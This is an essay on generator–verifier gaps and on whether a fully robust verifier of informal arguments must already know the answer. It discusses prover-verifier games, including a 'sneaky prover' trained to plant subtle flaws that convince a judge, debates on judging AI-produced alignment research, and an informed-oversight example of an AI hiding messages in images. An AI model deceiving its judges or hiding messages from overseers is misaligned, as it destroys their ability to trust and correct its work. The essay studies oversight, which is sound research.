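# Whether a fully robust verifier of informal arguments must already be able to solve the task

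## Provers, verifiers and the gap between producing and checking an answer

A prover, honest or not, is a person or system that offers an answer with an argument for it. A verifier is a person or system that accepts or rejects that argument. Both words come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem needs. Researchers in AI safety borrowed them because language models (programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that write text) now give people answers they could not have worked out themselves, and people have to decide whether to believe those answers. A verifier is useful when checking an answer takes less work than producing it. According to one argument, this advantage vanishes for reasoning in ordinary language if no possible prover can fool the verifier, because the verifier would then have to know the answer already.

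*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of a conference organiser who asks a language model to audit a long schedule. The model is the prover and the organiser is the verifier. The model replies that the schedule has no clashes, and the organiser can compare speakers and rooms against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements, checking one requirement picked at random exposes the fault with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies.

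Now suppose the model adds that this schedule will suit the participants better than last year's because it has fewer talks late on Friday and keeps related sessions close together. This is an informal argument, meaning one made in ordinary language, with unstated premises and no mechanical rule for deciding whether each step is valid. The organiser has no list of requirements to sample from when checking it. Participants might like late talks on Friday, or they might dislike them but mind the early start on Saturday more.

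In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error eleven years later. Heawood rescued enough of the method to prove that five colours are enough, but a correct proof for four came only in 1976. Kempe was the prover and his readers were the verifiers. A proof of this kind is much more rigorous than the case for a conference schedule, but it is also prose for a trained reader and leaves out steps that such a reader should be able to fill in.

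A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean, and a program checks the steps one by one. Someone may still have to judge informally whether the formal statement matches the original problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs bearing on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the released proofs.

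### Why checking looks easier than solving

The usual illustration is a sudoku, which Basu and Sabin (2026) also use in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Filling in the grid can be painstaking, while checking a full grid takes seconds. Factorisation shows the same gap at a larger scale. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring the 270-digit challenge number RSA-896 with Claude in September 2026. The page gives two 135-digit factors, and anyone who doubts the result can check it by multiplying them, without knowing how Weis and the model found them.

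Complexity theorists have a name for problems like these. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly with no certificate at all. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.)

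In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is trivial for a computer.

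Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the gap between solving and checking is, in general, a well-supported conjecture. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and Fortnow agrees but does not expect to live to see a proof. Fortnow also warns against reading too much practical meaning into the conjecture. P and NP could be equal through an algorithm too slow to use, or they could differ while ordinary software works well on the cases people care about.

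The generator–verifier gap is the more useful notion for a particular task and solver. It is the amount by which checking an answer is easier or more reliable than producing it. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between recall and recognition, since a person who cannot recall a name may still pick it out of a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea through both fields and also lists exceptions. One earlier study found no gap when the language model Qwen-2 answered factual questions from a standard benchmark, and another documented tasks on which models seemed better at producing answers than at checking them. The gap therefore has to be measured for each task, since a gap on sudoku is not evidence of one on conference scheduling, let alone economic policy.

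### Judges that are weaker than the model

AI developers depend on this gap when they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score some answers without anyone's judgment, for instance by running tests on computer code. No such program exists for creative writing or experimental design, so developers rely largely on ratings from human experts or other language models (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

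The judge may be much weaker than the model it scores. Elasky and colleagues deliberately set up such pairs, using tasks with known answers so that they could grade the judge too. In one pair, the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles on its own, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Such a judge is useful only if it can recognise good answers it could not have found.

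The judge does more harm by accepting a bad answer than by rejecting a good one. A false rejection only withholds a reward the model had earned, whereas a false acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning, which Elasky and colleagues give as a reason for caring most about false acceptances. Since the model will produce more of whatever the judge accepts, a flaw that the judge misses only occasionally can become common in the model's answers.

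*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) defines a verifier as something that is sound, takes little effort to run compared with producing an answer, and is robust under optimisation, meaning that a generator trained against it cannot systematically collect reward for false claims. According to the paper, only formally grounded domains have verifiers with all three properties today: proof checkers, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and model judges stop being robust if a generator is trained against them hard enough. This claim is about existing judges and leaves open whether a better one is possible.

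### Soundness and completeness

A good verifier is both sound and complete. It is sound if it accepts no wrong argument from any prover in a stated class. It is complete if, for every question in the domain, an honest prover has a correct argument that the verifier accepts.

Neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone. A verifier that rejects every argument is sound, because it never accepts a wrong one, and a verifier that accepts every argument is complete, because it never rejects a right one. Building either verifier requires no knowledge of the subject, so any interesting claim about what a verifier must know has to assume both properties.

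The standard definition with error rates shuts out these idle verifiers by a small piece of arithmetic. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, call a proof system valid under these conditions:

- if the claim is true, the verifier accepts the honest prover's case with probability at least 1 − ε_c;
- if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whichever prover it faces;
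- ε_c + ε_s < 1.

Suppose a verifier ignores the argument and accepts with some fixed probability p. Completeness requires p ≥ 1 − ε_c and soundness requires p ≤ ε_s, so ε_c + ε_s ≥ 1, which violates the last condition. A verifier that rejects everything is the case p = 0.

In practice, improving one of the two properties tends to worsen the other. Zhang and colleagues assume that the human verifier can make mistakes and that even an honest model can answer a fair question badly. Each additional check then makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also makes a true claim more likely to fail.

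The definition of completeness above is stronger than the classical one. In the classical setting, the prover always argues for "yes", and completeness requires only that true claims have acceptable proofs. When the right answer is "no", the verifier just has to reject the prover's argument. Under the definition above, every question in the domain must have a correct argument for its right answer, so a yes-or-no question whose answer is "no" needs an acceptable argument for "no". This requirement is hard to meet for informal arguments, since many questions that people argue about may have no argument on either side that ought to convince a careful reader.

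### The prover–verifier game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned these definitions into a training method for neural networks. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question and is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover, which is more powerful, sends the verifier one message and is rewarded if the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two therefore have the same interest when the correct answer is "yes", but the prover gains by deceiving the verifier when it is "no".

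In one example, a verifier must decide whether a small picture contains a blue plus sign. The verifier can look at only part of the picture, so the prover tells it where to look. If there is a blue plus, the prover sends its position, and the verifier looks there and accepts. If there is none, the prover sends the position of the patch most like a plus, and the verifier looks there and rejects. The message helps even though the verifier has no reason to trust the prover, because the verifier can check that patch itself.

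Anil and colleagues showed that the order of play matters. The game has the right solutions if the verifier chooses its strategy before the question and the prover's reply come. If the verifier chooses after seeing the question, it can adopt the rule "always give this answer", with the correct answer filled in, and the prover becomes irrelevant. They call this the trivial verifier. When both sides choose at once, play can also get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, since neither side can start a useful exchange alone.

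Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, adapted the game to language models and grade-school mathematics problems. Their verifier judges a written solution and gives it a score for how convincing it is. One larger language model plays the prover in two roles, and its instructions tell it which role it has:

- The helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are correct and that the verifier finds convincing.
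- The sneaky prover earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and that the verifier finds convincing. Its instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. The provers then train against the new verifier, and the cycle repeats. In the version that worked best, a solution that scores no better than the average for its problem gets a fixed penalty. If it scores above the average, the prover gains the margin as reward when the solution fits its role and loses the same amount when it doesn't, so a sneaky prover is penalized for writing a persuasive correct solution.

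Anil and colleagues require soundness against any prover, while Kirchner and colleagues require it only against provers from the same model family as the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues also say they expect neither models nor people to be perfectly sound or complete in informal domains, and they settle for approximate soundness and completeness.

### Wrong answers and wrong arguments

The word "incorrect" in these rules could refer to a solution's final answer or to its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues grade a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one. One of their problems concerns a student who sits three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, so the third takes 180 − 135 = 45 minutes. A solution could also reach 45 minutes by claiming that a last exam is always as long as the first. It would be graded as correct, and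 a verifier would be penalized for marking it down, although any teacher would mark it down too. Kirchner and colleagues asked their human raters to judge the solution and not the final answer, so the paper uses both standards.

Readers of proofs use the stricter standard. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that must judge a proof incorrect if it labels any step incorrect. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one that gives a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound overall but it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a critical gap. Kempe's proof fails by this standard, although four colours are enough. Mathematicians often meet such cases. Within days of OpenAI's October release, three of its proofs had been withdrawn and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues describe as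 normal for frontier mathematics.

From here on, a wrong argument means an argument for a false conclusion. Kempe's proof is flawed but not wrong in this sense, because its conclusion is true. Catching wrong arguments is what matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, and it requires less of the verifier than catching every flaw. An argument that claims to settle a question but reaches a false conclusion must contain a false premise or a faulty step, so a verifier that catches every such fault also catches every wrong argument. But a verifier that catches every wrong argument could still accept Kempe's proof.

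A fully robust verifier is complete, and sound against every prover, with no limit on the prover's skill or effort. Must such a verifier of informal arguments already be able to answer the questions itself?

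## The argument that a fully robust verifier must know the answer

The argument that it must has four premises:

1. A fully robust verifier accepts a correct argument for every question in its domain and never accepts a wrong one.
2. In an informal domain, every wrong answer has some argument that matches the correct one on every feature the verifier can check without knowing the answer.
3. So only knowledge of the answer can separate the two arguments.
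4. A verifier with that knowledge could have answered the question by itself.

The conclusion is that the generator–verifier gap is zero. If judging an answer requires everything that producing it requires, the prover has not reduced the work the verifier must do.

For any question, premise 1 implies that the verifier accepts some correct argument. By premise 2, there is also a wrong argument with the same checkable features. If the verifier decided on those features alone, it would accept the wrong argument too, contradicting premise 1. It must therefore use something else, and by premise 2 that can only be knowledge of the answer. Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because the verifier would then accept both arguments with the same probability, which violates Hammond and Adam-Day's condition on the two error rates.

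The argument is therefore valid, provided that "could have answered" in premise 4 means "could have answered with no more work than checking takes". Premise 1 only defines "fully robust", and premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. Anyone who grants that the verifier is fully robust but rejects the conclusion must reject premise 2 or premise 4.

### Two letters about one leg

Suppose a woman has a red, swollen calf and a slight fever. She took a long flight five days ago and scratched the same leg while gardening the next day. Her brother, who has no medical training, receives two well-written letters about her. One argues that she has a blood clot, because sitting still for hours slows blood flow in the legs, a clot can make one calf red and swollen and cause a slight fever, and most scratches heal without trouble. The other argues that she has a skin infection, because a scratch can let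 bacteria in, infected skin turns red and swells, infections cause fever, and most passengers never get a clot.

The brother is the verifier. He can check the dates, look up each general statement in a textbook and make sure that neither letter leaves out a symptom. Both letters pass these checks and differ only on whether the flight or the scratch matters more in this case. If he could judge that, he could make the diagnosis without either letter.

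A doctor could check more. If the redness has spread outwards from the scratch, the letter about the clot has to explain why, and a doctor may catch a false statement in the explanation. Premise 2 then holds for the doctor only if someone could write a better letter that passes this check and all the others.

### How much premise 2 claims

Experience offers plenty of support for the weaker claim that for any check, some wrong argument passes it. One letter might omit the spreading redness, and another might mention it but misstate its cause. A doctor who checks for both faults rejects both letters. Premise 2 requires a single wrong letter that passes every check, so examples of people being fooled don't establish it, however many there are.

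In another respect, premise 2 claims more than the argument needs. The argument needs only one wrong answer per question that can be defended as convincingly as the right one. The brother can rule out a broken arm by ordinary checks, whatever a letter says, and still be unable to choose between the clot and the infection.

Premise 2 is also false of some informal domains. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. People can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

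One such task is deciding whether a body of research shows that a new AI system is safe. Ten papers might each present sound evidence that the system has no hidden goals, yet all depend on the same doubtful assumption about how such systems behave. The combined evidence is then much weaker than it seems, but a reviewer who checks the papers one at a time finds nothing wrong. This comes close to premise 2, but a reviewer could still spot the shared assumption without knowing whether the system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues warn that spotting it may be hard, because a group of papers can share a dependence that doesn't show up between any two of them.

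An example about refrigerators may support premise 2 better. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, imagines an AI that gives a shopper a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one by the shopper's own long-term values. The proof has to start from assumptions about those values. A shopper who doesn't understand their own values well enough can't tell whether the assumptions are right, even if every later step is formal. But this shopper lacks knowledge of their values, and someone who knew their values perfectly could check the assumptions and still not know which of a hundred refrigerators suits them best. So premise 4 needs its own argument even where premise 2 looks strong.

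### What "already know" could mean

The steps up to premise 3 show only that the verifier knows the answer when it gives its verdict. Someone who has just multiplied Weis's two factors also knows the factors of RSA-896, but learned them from Weis. If "already know" means knowing the answer after reading the argument, the conclusion is trivial, because it is just as true of factoring, where the gap between verifying and solving is enormous. For there to be no gap, the verifier must have been able to find the answer before reading anything.

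Premise 4 shifts from one meaning to the other. Suppose both letters mention that an ultrasound scan can show a clot in the leg. The brother, who had never heard of such a scan, arranges one and learns the answer. The letters could be equally persuasive, as in premise 2, so that he can tell them apart only by knowing the answer. But he could not have learned it by himself. Even the wrong letter helped him, much as a prover can help by saying where in a picture to look for a blue plus sign.

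The claim is also ambiguous about how much computation the verifier may use. In principle, a fully robust verifier could find the answer without a prover by checking every possible text until it accepted one. A sudoku checker could solve puzzles the same way, but solving would still be much harder than checking, because the search could take longer than the age of the universe. The claim is interesting only if the verifier can find the answer with about as much computation as it needs to check one.

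Premise 4 is nearly true of some verifiers. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* studies one that can decide whether an unfinished text can still be completed in a way that meets the requirements, and shows that access to this verifier can make an intractable generation problem tractable, even in very simple settings. Suppose the answer is 20 words long and each word comes from a list of 1,000, so there are 10⁶⁰ possible texts. With this verifier, a program can try each word in first place, keep one that the verifier approves, and move on to the next place, which takes at most 20,000 queries. But a fully robust verifier is only required to judge complete arguments, not whether an unfinished one can be completed successfully.

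It also matters whether the claim is about one question or a whole domain. For the woman with the swollen leg, one of two simple rules never accepts a wrong letter, even if nobody knows which: "accept only letters that conclude it is a clot" or "accept only letters that conclude it is an infection". A comment under Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) makes the same point about computer programs. For any single program, either a machine that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about whether the program eventually stops. The hard part is building one verifier that works for every question, including those that nobody has answered yet.

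The strong version of the conclusion is therefore that a fully robust verifier can answer every question in its domain before reading any argument, using about as much computation as it takes to check one argument. Premises 1 to 3 don't establish this, so most of the support for it has to come from premise 4.

### The forum exchange of 2022

People who have defended something like this argument were mostly discussing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In 2022 Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. Researchers would build an AI system just good enough to do alignment research, and people would concentrate on evaluating its results. On the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, Wentworth objected that developers who select for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also select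 for proposals that fool the reviewer.

Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training AI with human feedback, thought this depended on the field. He thought good work was far easier to recognise than to produce in mathematics, physics and computer science, even without formal statements, and put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth replied that good work is easy to recognise in fields that already have precise mathematical versions of their main concepts, which alignment lacks. Christiano answered that people can recognise a good formulation of a concept much more easily than they can come up with one.

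Christiano also pointed out that if evaluating alignment proposals were as hard as writing them, a person who found a good proposal would struggle to convince anyone else to use it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, expected the opposite problem, that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments that look good but contain hidden flaws. Dai cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Dai thought formalising the argument wouldn't help much, since someone would still have to argue informally that the formal concepts match the ones people care about. Dai also asked how people who did learn to distrust persuasive arguments and keep looking for flaws would know when to stop.

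A verifier that can't tell a good argument from a bad one may reject both, so that good proposals convince nobody, as Christiano feared, or accept both and let bad proposals through, as Dai feared. Dai's examples are good evidence that human readers aren't sound verifiers, but weaker evidence for premise 2, which is about every verifier that lacks the answer, however careful.

Dai came closest to premise 4 with the example of AES, a widely used cipher. Christiano had maintained that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Dai asked how much work had gone into learning what a good cipher must withstand, and guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth as much. If people learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, designing one would be trivial compared with the earlier effort. I don't think this contradicts Christiano's claim, because the two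 were counting different kinds of work.

Once cryptographers have learned how to judge ciphers, they can use that knowledge on every new design. Christiano was talking about the effort each judgment takes after that.

Wentworth also offered a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, many would look like good alignment proposals to a given reviewer, but only a tiny fraction of those would be good. Another participant illustrated this with numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ texts look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising text picked at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. Christiano objected that the same argument would count equally against proposals by human researchers, because it leaves out how proposals are written.

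That objection works for ordinary provers, who don't pick texts at random. It is weaker against full robustness, because a fully robust verifier can't pass even one bad text from any prover. But the count assumes a particular reviewer, and a better reviewer would find fewer bad texts promising. Christiano called it obviously wrong to expect evaluation to stay as hard as generation until the evaluator is nearly perfect, and Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

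Leike took a position between them. He doubted that people could learn to reject every bad proposal, but was optimistic about the weaker claim that people would be better at evaluating proposals than at writing them if they had the same AI assistants for both tasks.

### Replies to premises 2 and 4

Later that year, Wentworth's post on verification gave an example in which checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, concedes similar exceptions. For example, a hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. It is easy to apply one to a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a given string came from a picture of a dog.

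In both examples, though, the prover gives the verifier an object without an argument. If the prover also supplies the original picture, the verifier can easily check the hash by computing it again. If the prover says how many steps the program takes to stop, the verifier can run it for that long. The examples show that some objects are hard to judge unaided, but not that arguments about them are hard to judge.

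Christiano replied to Wentworth that a person who receives unclear work can send it back, which challenges premise 2. A verifier is complete if it accepts at least one correct argument for each question, so it can insist on a form that makes flaws hard to hide, such as one where it can check each step separately. It then remains complete only if every question has a correct argument in that form, which is plausible for many computer programs but much less so for policy forecasts. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for cases that seem clear and still fool the verifier.

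Christiano's other reply was that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and Christiano found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. If a critic searches for flaws, the verifier can check things it would never have noticed, which weakens premise 2. Premise 4 is also weakened, because a verifier that can confirm a flaw may be unable to find it or the right answer. Wentworth pointed to juries, which are unreliable even though each side's lawyers point out the other's mistakes. A critic also can't help with an obfuscated argument, because nobody can locate its flaw.

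How far premise 2 holds also depends on the subject. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and considers work that resembles philosophy harder to judge. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, considers the worry that an AI will make reasonable points and people will have no idea whether they are correct. Clymer proposes grading how the AI changes its beliefs in response to evidence, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. Developers could then test the AI on discoveries made after its training data ends. However, this method is not sound against every prover, because a dishonest one could imitate good reasoning while being graded. Clymer accepts that the method fails if the AI is badly misaligned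 from the start.

### Replies that give up full robustness

Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if making an error meant a death sentence, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. He thus denied that anyone needs the verifier described in the four-premise argument, without disputing the argument itself.

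Leike gives some evidence that imperfect checking can take much less time than doing the task. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of acceptance decisions. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the share NeurIPS accepts, would agree on 62.5%. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision was correct, since both committees can miss the same flaw. Leike acknowledges that arguments built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones.

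Wentworth argued in a 2024 post that the main obstacle to delegation is the delegator's ignorance. People buy chairs and keyboards with faults they don't know to look for, and Wentworth expects them to accept alignment research with the same kind of fault. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this shows only that verification is hard. Shah said that to show verification is no easier than generation, Wentworth would have to argue that making a better chair from scratch is as easy as noticing what is wrong with this one. Wentworth replied to such criticism that a single property can be enough to block delegation if safety depends on it and people can't verify it.

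This kind of failure can occur without deception. Dai suggested in 2026 that even AI systems that try hard to solve alignment may produce only solutions that "look good to humans and themselves". Bowkis and colleagues add that training an AI on human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

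## Finding a flaw and knowing that the conclusion is false

According to premise 3, only knowledge of the answer can separate a right argument from a wrong one that looks the same to the verifier. Real readers reject arguments in two ways. In rejection by flaw, the reader finds a faulty step. In rejection by conclusion, the reader already knows or believes that the conclusion is false and rejects the argument without finding a flaw in it.

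Heawood rejected Kempe's proof that four colours are enough to colour any map because he found a flaw in it. He drew a map on which Kempe's recolouring method fails, but he didn't know whether four colours were enough, and nobody else knew for another 86 years. People usually reject the well-known "proof" that 1 = 2 because they know the conclusion is false. It starts from a = b, rearranges the equation for a few lines and arrives at 2 = 1. Most people are sure it is wrong well before they notice that one line divides by a − b, which is zero.

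A verifier that could reject an argument only by knowing that its conclusion is false would be as useless as the four-premise argument implies, because it could reject only answers it had already ruled out. Heawood's case shows that, at least in mathematics, a reader can reject an argument by finding a flaw in it, without knowing the answer. If a reader can do this for every wrong argument in some field, premise 2 is false for that reader in that field.

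Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion, as Kempe's did. A doctor who finds a false statement in the letter about the blood clot learns that the letter is no reason to believe there is a clot, but the patient may still have one.

### How much a passed check is worth

Often a reader who doesn't know the answer checks what they can, finds no flaw, and has to decide how much more to believe the conclusion.

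Suppose a verifier receives 1,000 answers, each with an argument, and 250 of the answers are right. Let r be the chance that a right answer's argument passes the verifier's checks, and let w be the chance that a wrong answer's argument passes. If r = 0.9, then 225 right answers pass. If w = 0.3, then 225 of the 750 wrong answers also pass, so half the answers that pass are right. If w = 0.01, only seven or eight wrong answers pass, and 97% of the answers that pass are right. But if w = 0.9, then 675 wrong answers pass, and only 25% of the answers that pass are right, the same share as before the check.

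The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written with odds (the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong):

posterior odds = prior odds × r/w

In the example the prior odds are 1 to 3. With r = 0.9 and w = 0.01, the ratio r/w is 90, so the posterior odds are 30 to 1.

The two kinds of rejection affect different terms in this formula. The verifier's existing beliefs about the conclusion set the prior odds. A verifier that is certain the conclusion is false has prior odds of zero, and no argument can change that. Skill at finding flaws lowers w, which raises r/w.

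The four-premise argument holds exactly when r = w. In that case, neither passing nor failing the checks changes the verifier's confidence, so it must have had all of that confidence before reading the argument. When r and w differ, the verifier learns something from the argument. This is true even if r is smaller than w, since a verifier could learn to distrust arguments that look too good. Hammond and Adam-Day's condition that the two error rates add up to less than 1 guarantees that r is greater than w.

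The value of w depends on who writes the arguments as well as on who checks them. Under premise 2, every question has a wrong argument that matches the right one, but if provers rarely find it, w can be far below r. Full soundness has to hold against a prover who always finds it, and for that prover w = r. A low measured w can therefore show that a verifier is useful against the provers in the test, but not that it is fully robust.

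### Declining an argument without refuting it

The idea that it takes an expert to check an expert goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*. In it, Socrates examines the proposal that wisdom is a "science of science", a general knowledge of what people know and don't know. He objects that someone with only this knowledge could not tell a real doctor from a quack, whether the quack was pretending or sincerely mistaken. Testing a doctor requires asking about health and disease, and only someone who knows medicine can judge the answers.

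This supports something weaker than premise 3. The examiner Plato has in mind needs to know medicine, but doesn't need to know what is wrong with a particular patient. Such an examiner could catch a quack who misunderstands fevers, even if the examiner had no diagnosis to offer. A layperson can also count how many of the doctor's patients recover. Neither method helps the brother with his two letters, since he knows no medicine and has to decide about one patient now.

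Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, considers what people in the brother's position should do. A friend had complained that too few people have the skill of accepting a conclusion once they have heard a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but decided a few hours later that it would be terrible if more people had this skill. He could out-argue most uneducated people whether or not he was right, and experts in other fields could do the same to him. He remembered reading Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and finding each of them obviously correct in turn. If false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, he reasoned, then he should ignore how convincing they are and keep his prior belief, which in this case meant trusting the archaeologists.

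That is the case r = w. Alexander finally gave up on Velikovsky because he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. Comparing incompatible theories is a practical way to learn about w without knowing the answer. If ten mutually incompatible theories all pass a reader's checks, at least nine wrong ones have passed.

A reader who follows the policy on subjects where they are easily fooled will reject every argument, including correct ones, as the idle verifier does.

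### An overseer that could have done the task

Socrates and Alexander expect someone with more knowledge to judge better. In what Christiano called the informed oversight problem, an overseer more capable than the system it oversees still can't judge what that system produces.

*Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example using sudoku. An AI has to fill in part of a grid so that the rest can still be completed. It works out a full solution and shows only some of the cells. The overseer is better at sudoku than the AI, but most of the solutions it finds disagree with the cells it was shown, so it can't tell whether those cells belong to any full solution. The AI knows that they do because it took them from one.

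The conference organiser could have the same difficulty, even if they can draw up a good schedule alone. Their schedule will differ from the model's in dozens of places, but that doesn't show the model's is bad, since many good schedules exist. Being able to solve a task lets a verifier reject an answer by its conclusion only when there are few enough right answers to compare it against. For open-ended tasks, the verifier needs to know something about the particular answer.

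In the sudoku case, the AI can remedy the problem by giving the full grid as its argument, which the overseer can check in seconds. In a harder example from Arbital, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An AI that hid a message could prove this by showing how to decode it, but, as a comment on the entry points out, an AI that hid nothing has no short proof of that. In this report's terms, completeness fails because the honest prover has no argument that the verifier ought to accept. The overseer could try to inspect how the AI arrived at the picture, but would then have to understand how that AI works.

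William Saunders suggested another solution in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The overseer finds a method that detects forbidden outputs at least occasionally, and sets a larger penalty when detection is less likely. If a hidden message gains the AI one point and the overseer catches one in a thousand, a penalty of 1,000 points means the AI loses slightly on average by hiding messages.

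Here w is 0.999. Passing the check barely raises the chance that a picture is clean, so the method deters the AI but gives the overseer little reason to trust any single picture. It also needs a detector with almost no false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags one clean picture in a thousand, an honest AI faces the same expected penalty as a dishonest one. The method can't work on outputs that have no chance of being detected, which is the case premise 2 describes.

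### Recognising an answer one could not have produced

To reject an argument because its conclusion is false, a verifier needs some knowledge of the answer. Premise 4 equates this knowledge with the ability to produce the answer, but experiments on factual knowledge suggest that language models can have one without the other.

*The Future of Facts* trained eight open models only on plain statements of invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and tested them throughout training. All of them learned to recognise the right answer before they could supply it. For a period, they recognised it well above chance but almost never supplied it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to supply the answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

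Something similar happens with real facts in larger models. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. Shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the right ones (r = 0.8) and 12% of the wrong ones (w = 0.12). If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, and GPT-5.4's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. When it accepts just one, that score is right about 97% of the time.

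These tests contained no arguments, so GPT-5.4 had no flaws to find and could only have been rejecting claims based on their conclusions. It did so fairly reliably for scores it often couldn't recall. This counts against premise 4, at least for facts that somebody has written down and a model has read. It is less relevant to questions that nobody has answered yet, because there is no known answer for a model to recognise.

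The same experiments show how a plausible wrong answer raises w. After training on an updated version of an invented fact, models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers when shown them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker version of this when tested on weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later than one picked at random from the top ten. A prover who wanted to deceive them would therefore choose a song from a neighbouring week.

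### Whether better solvers are better verifiers

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because experts can say which steps of an argument are sound. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. They counted a step as correct only if it was properly justified and didn't rest on an earlier mistake. 58% of the steps met this standard.

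Each of the three models then judged its own solutions. For every problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right (the solve rate) with the share it judged the same way the mathematicians did (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher for all three models on all but a few problems. This makes Pandit and colleagues optimistic that a verifier may not have to be as capable as the model it checks.

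The comparison is easier to win than it looks. Let s be the share of correct steps, a the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and b the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. The verification rate is then

s·a + (1 − s)·b

A verifier that accepts every step without reading it has a = 1 and b = 0, so its verification rate equals the solve rate, s. For its verification rate to exceed its solve rate, a model only has to flag more bad steps than good ones.

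The average of a and b is a fairer measure, on which a model that accepts every step scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 87% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83% when judging the steps of all 200 solutions, so both were clearly finding flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71% and labelled the great majority of steps as correct. Only four of the 72 solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were correct throughout.

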